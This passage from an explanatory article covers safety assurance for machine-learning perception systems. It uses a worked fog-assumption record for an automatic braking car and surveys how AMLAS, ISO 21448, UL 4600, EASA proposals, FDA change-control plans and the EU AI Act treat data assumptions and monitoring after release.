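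| 3. Data | Set requirements for the data and check them | Images only of signs found on British roads |
| 4. Learning | Train candidates, record each design decision and choose one | A YOLO detector that starts from a network for trucks |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen network on data its developers have not used, and prove properties where possible | Find the density of fog at which the score falls below 0.90 |
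| 6. Deployment | Record assumptions about hardware, sensors and inputs, test the installed network and plan its monitoring | Repeat the tests after converting the network for a smaller software library |

Translating the stage 1 requirement into the stage 2 requirement is easy to get wrong. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs without a false alarm, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the stage 2 requirement but misses twice as many signs as stage 1 allows. AMLAS requires engineers to justify the translation, so a careful reviewer should notice the problem.

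The limit on false detections also depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 1% means 18 false detections a minute. The control software has to filter them out, which is much harder if one advertising board causes all 18 in a row.

Engineers use a robustness proof at stage 5, where they also have to argue that the proved property captures the purpose of the safety requirement and that the verifier's model represents both the network and its surroundings. Paterson and colleagues suggest finding the highest fog density at which the detector still meets its requirement. If normal operation stays below that density, engineers may argue that the detector is robust enough. That fog will stay below that density is an assumption about British weather, which no analysis of the network can support.

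### Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data

Stage 3 has four requirements for data.

- **Relevance** means that the data represent the place of use and the system's own sensors. The example uses images from Germany, taken with a different camera. Paterson and colleagues accept the camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical, and they remove signs that Britain does not use. But the remaining images still show traffic that drives on the right, so signs tend to stand on the other side of the picture.
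- **Completeness** means that the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. There were too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. Given how little simulated fog helped detectors in real fog, they should test the result in real rain.
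- **Accuracy** concerns measurement and labelling. Each box has to contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The developers train the people who draw the boxes and check a random sample.
- **Balance** means enough examples of each class. The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs.

None of these requirements ensures that conditions appear in the data as often as they occur on the road. For verification, AMLAS even recommends data that over-represent difficult but realistic cases. Such data are good for finding failures, but the error rate measured on them is not λ.

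At stage 1 of AMLAS, engineers estimate how many stop signs a car meets per 1,000 miles, and at stage 6 they record the input distribution they expect. They must weight the test results by these frequencies to obtain a failure probability.

### Datasheets and model cards

Developers often have some of this information already, in datasheets and model cards. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. A datasheet records why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card describes a model's intended uses and reports its performance separately for relevant groups and conditions.

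For the braking car, a datasheet could show that nearly all the pedestrian photographs come from crossings in one town. A model card could give the miss rates by day, at night and in fog. Anyone planning to sell the car on a foggy coast would need both.

Neither document has to state how often each condition will occur in a particular product's use, which safety claims depend on that frequency, or who must act when it changes. Dataset creators could hardly provide this information because they do not know every system that will use their data, so the makers of the complete system have to write it themselves.

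### A record for the fog assumption

The braking car's makers first need to know how much fog their safety claim can tolerate. With the backup sensor, they want both sensors to miss the same pedestrian in at most 0.00009 of encounters. Joint misses by day and at night come to 0.0000028. In fog, both sensors miss 2.5% of pedestrians. If f is the share of encounters in fog, the car meets the target as long as

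0.0000028 + 0.025 · f ≤ 0.00009

This allows f to rise to about 0.0035, or 0.35%. The makers' estimate is 0.1%, but the claim does not depend on that exact figure. They should therefore record the limit as the assumption and the estimate as evidence for it. A full record, again with invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | In every region where we sell the car, at most 0.35% of encounters happen in fog (visibility of 50 to 200 m) |
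| Source | Test drives in the launch town |
| Evidence | 10 foggy encounters in 10,000, so the true share is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%; ten years of local visibility records |
| Claims that depend on it | Both sensors miss at most 0.00009 of pedestrians; the car fails to brake at most once per million hours |
| Related assumptions | In fog, the network misses 5% and the backup 50%, independently of each other |
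| Monitor | Cars report the visibility at each encounter that either sensor detects; we count these by region in blocks of 10,000 |
| Alarm threshold | 20 foggy encounters in one block |
| Owner | Head of field safety, who can order the action alone |
| Action if it fails | Within a day, limit speed in fog to 30 km/h in that region; within a month, recalculate both claims; stop sales there if either fails |
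| Next review | Before any new region, sensor or network version, and at least once a year |

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed ones. If the true share is 0.1%, a block has about a 1 in 300 chance of causing a false alarm. If it is 0.35%, the chance of no alarm is about 1 in 400.

The count takes time. If 10,000 cars in a region each drive for an hour a day, they have about 100 encounters a day, so a block lasts 100 days. On the coast, where 2% of encounters happen in fog, the twentieth fog encounter would come after about ten days. By then, both sensors would have missed the same pedestrian in about 0.5 encounters on average. Each car therefore still needs its own runtime monitor, and the makers should check the coast's weather records before selling any cars there.

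The count also leaves out encounters that both sensors miss. This hardly matters when they are 2.5% of encounters in fog, but in fog so thick that both sensors miss nearly everyone, the count would fall as the danger rose. The makers could guard against this by comparing the count with readings from weather stations.

### Reopening a claim

A conventional safety case describes a system as it was at approval. In a dynamic safety case, engineers link claims to measurements from use and reopen a claim when a measurement crosses its limit. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. One of them, online monitoring, uses runtime monitors and fallbacks, as in a scheme by Denney and Pai for aircraft that taxi with the help of neural networks.

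Offline monitoring is used to detect changes that call the requirements themselves into question. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a tool that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue, an error that a count of correct classifications would not reveal. The original hazard analysis did not include this problem, so the team had to return to stage 1.

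The records must also match the version of the system in use. Zheng and colleagues recommend written contracts that list a component's assumptions about sensor quality, surroundings, delays and distribution shift. They would give each contract a version and revise it along with the model, training data, operating domain and evidence from use. How much work engineers have to redo depends on what changed.

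| Change | What to redo | What engineers can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | All tests and robustness proofs, joint tests with the backup sensor, monitors that use the network's internal values | ODD, hazard analysis, shares of conditions |
| New camera | Checks that the data resemble its images, then everything in the row above | Shares of conditions |
| New chip or software library | Tests of the installed network | Datasets, ODD |
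| New region | Shares of conditions, search for missing conditions, failure probability, alarm thresholds | Proofs about the test images, miss rates in conditions that look the same |
| Newly discovered hazard | Hazard analysis and the requirements that follow from it | Test results |

Retraining can invalidate a record about the environment even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a new version of the braking network halves the misses by day and at night but misses 10% of pedestrians in fog instead of 5%. Under the assumed mix, λ falls from 0.000329 to 0.00024, so the new version looks better. But the car can now tolerate fog in only 0.18% of encounters, so the old alarm, set at 0.2% (20 in 10,000), would come too late.

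### What the main texts require

The main standards and laws mostly tell makers what to define, justify and monitor. None of them sets a maximum failure probability for a pedestrian detector, or an input distribution on which to test one.

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Inputs and operating conditions | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (vehicles) | Published in 2022 | Search for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour | Watch for new hazards |
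| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in vehicles) | Published in December 2024 | Define the input space; set and check safety requirements for datasets | Monitor and maintain the AI system |
| UL 4600 (vehicles without a supervising driver) | Third edition published in 2023 | Define the ODD and argue for safety within it | Measure whether the claims still hold |
| NPA 2025-07 (European aviation) | Proposal | Evidence for a declared operational domain, representative data | Monitor performance |
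| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | Draft | Requirements for performance and data quality | No learning during operation |
| FDA change-control plans (US medical devices) | Final guidance since December 2024 | Suitable data for each planned change | Make approved kinds of change without a new application |
| EU AI Act | In force, but most high-risk rules do not yet apply | Data that suit the purpose and setting | Follow a monitoring plan |

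#### Vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but misses people in fog. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level. The braking car's support gap, such as snow that nobody tested, belongs with the unknown ones. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with a standard of this kind, because AMLAS covers only the network. They also report that AMLAS supported the work on ISO/PAS 8800, which applies similar ideas to AI in road vehicles.

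UL 4600 requires a safety case but does not set a pass mark or a required number of test miles. Its safety performance indicators are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds, and the count of foggy encounters would be one. The standard would not apply to the braking car, because it has a driver, but the carmaker could still use such indicators.

#### Aviation

NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026), proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Under EASA's framework, an applicant needs evidence that the system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, controls on how representative the data are, and performance monitoring. EASA also suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge cases and how they will detect data drift.

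The rules are not yet complete. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue a second proposal in 2026, but the agency's September 2026 list of recent work contains only the first. In June, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a new version of its guidance, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning.

ED-324/ARP6983 is the joint industry standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that had already received about 1,800 comments. The draft covers only supervised networks that do not learn in operation, and only up to development assurance level C. Functions whose failure could kill people usually need level A or B, which the draft does not cover. Publication was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE now gives December 31, 2026, with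 supporting documents to follow in June 2027.

The same presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". That makes sense for fixed code, but the real distribution Q can move away from P even if a qualified network does not change. The network's qualification alone therefore does not show that the evidence still applies.

#### Medical devices in the United States

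In the United States, a manufacturer that retrains an approved medical device may have to apply to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the FDA has approved in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, states how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a retina-screening network could plan to retrain it for a new camera and commit to a minimum sensitivity.

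This addresses much of what engineers must redo after retraining. However, the plan covers changes to the device. A diagnostic model can become less accurate at a new hospital without anyone modifying it, and the manufacturer still has to notice that decline.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to record assumptions about data. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers of high-risk systems must have practices for "the formulation of assumptions", particularly about what the data should measure and represent. They must also identify relevant gaps in the data. Datasets must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where it will be used. For the retina network, that setting could include whether nurses can darken the room.

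The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to be accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and it requires providers to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A provider would therefore have to mention fog if it affects accuracy, but neither article explicitly requires the provider to state how often fog was assumed to occur when calculating average accuracy.

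Article 15 also requires resilience to errors that arise in a system's environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links this non-adversarial robustness to distribution shift, and gives a new X-ray machine and feedback loops as causes. Article 15's specific rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn. TaxiNet's network did not keep learning, but its steering errors changed the images it received later, so only the general duty of resilience would cover a system like it.

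The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after release. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to adopt guidance with a template for these plans.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that meets the official European standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems was ready, on quality management, according to a recent update to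 the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Providers therefore have no official standard for deciding when data are "sufficiently representative".

The braking car would not come directly under Articles 10, 15 and 72 even in 2028. Cars and aircraft belong to Section B of the act's Annex I, and only a few articles apply directly to products in that section. Lawmakers must take the act's requirements into account when they write new rules for those products. For aviation, the omnibus refers to the chapter that contains Articles 10 and 15 but not to Article 72, although EASA's framework includes monitoring. For machinery, which the omnibus moved to Section B, it includes Article 72 as well.

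Older systems may also be exempt, because most high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. On a plain reading, if a hospital starts using an old diagnostic model on a different patient population, the model's design has not changed, although its probability of failure may be quite different.

### Do these documents make systems safer?

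Public documentation often leaves out the conditions of testing. In 2021, Eric Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 FDA-approved AI medical devices. For 126 devices, the evidence came only from retrospective studies, which use data collected in the past. For 93, the summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information, but hospitals cannot see it to check whether their own patients resemble the test patients.

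Voluntary documents have similar gaps. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2024. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among those they most often left blank. Most of these models are not safety-critical products, so the finding shows how developers document models when nobody checks the documentation.

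Evidence that fuller documentation prevents accidents is much weaker. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But the same reforms moved offshore safety to a new regulator, so we cannot isolate the effect of the documents from later accident figures. Paterson and colleagues cite applications of AMLAS to a sepsis treatment adviser, a wildfire alert system and automatic braking for pedestrians. These show that engineers can carry out the method, but Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating it. They list as open questions how to set precise safety metrics, how to justify the four data requirements, and how to monitor whether evidence remains valid.

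The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and may overlook evidence that it is not. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. The loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people, supports her concern. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had missed serious dangers.

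Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focused on risks, and understandable to the people who operate the equipment. Other defenders propose writing possible objections into the argument as "defeaters", which engineers must answer before they accept a claim. AMLAS has a similar safeguard, in which people independent of the developers collect the verification data and look for difficult cases. These replies are reasonable, because a team working from a checklist can be just as keen to pass. But a defeater helps only if somebody thinks of it, and a reviewer who depends on the makers for work may not pursue an objection.

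The makers set the threshold for the fog record before they saw any data from the coast, so they cannot easily explain away the twentieth foggy encounter. But they also chose what to count, so if the network mistakes a painted wall for a bus, no record will trigger an alarm unless somebody had already thought to look for that kind of error.
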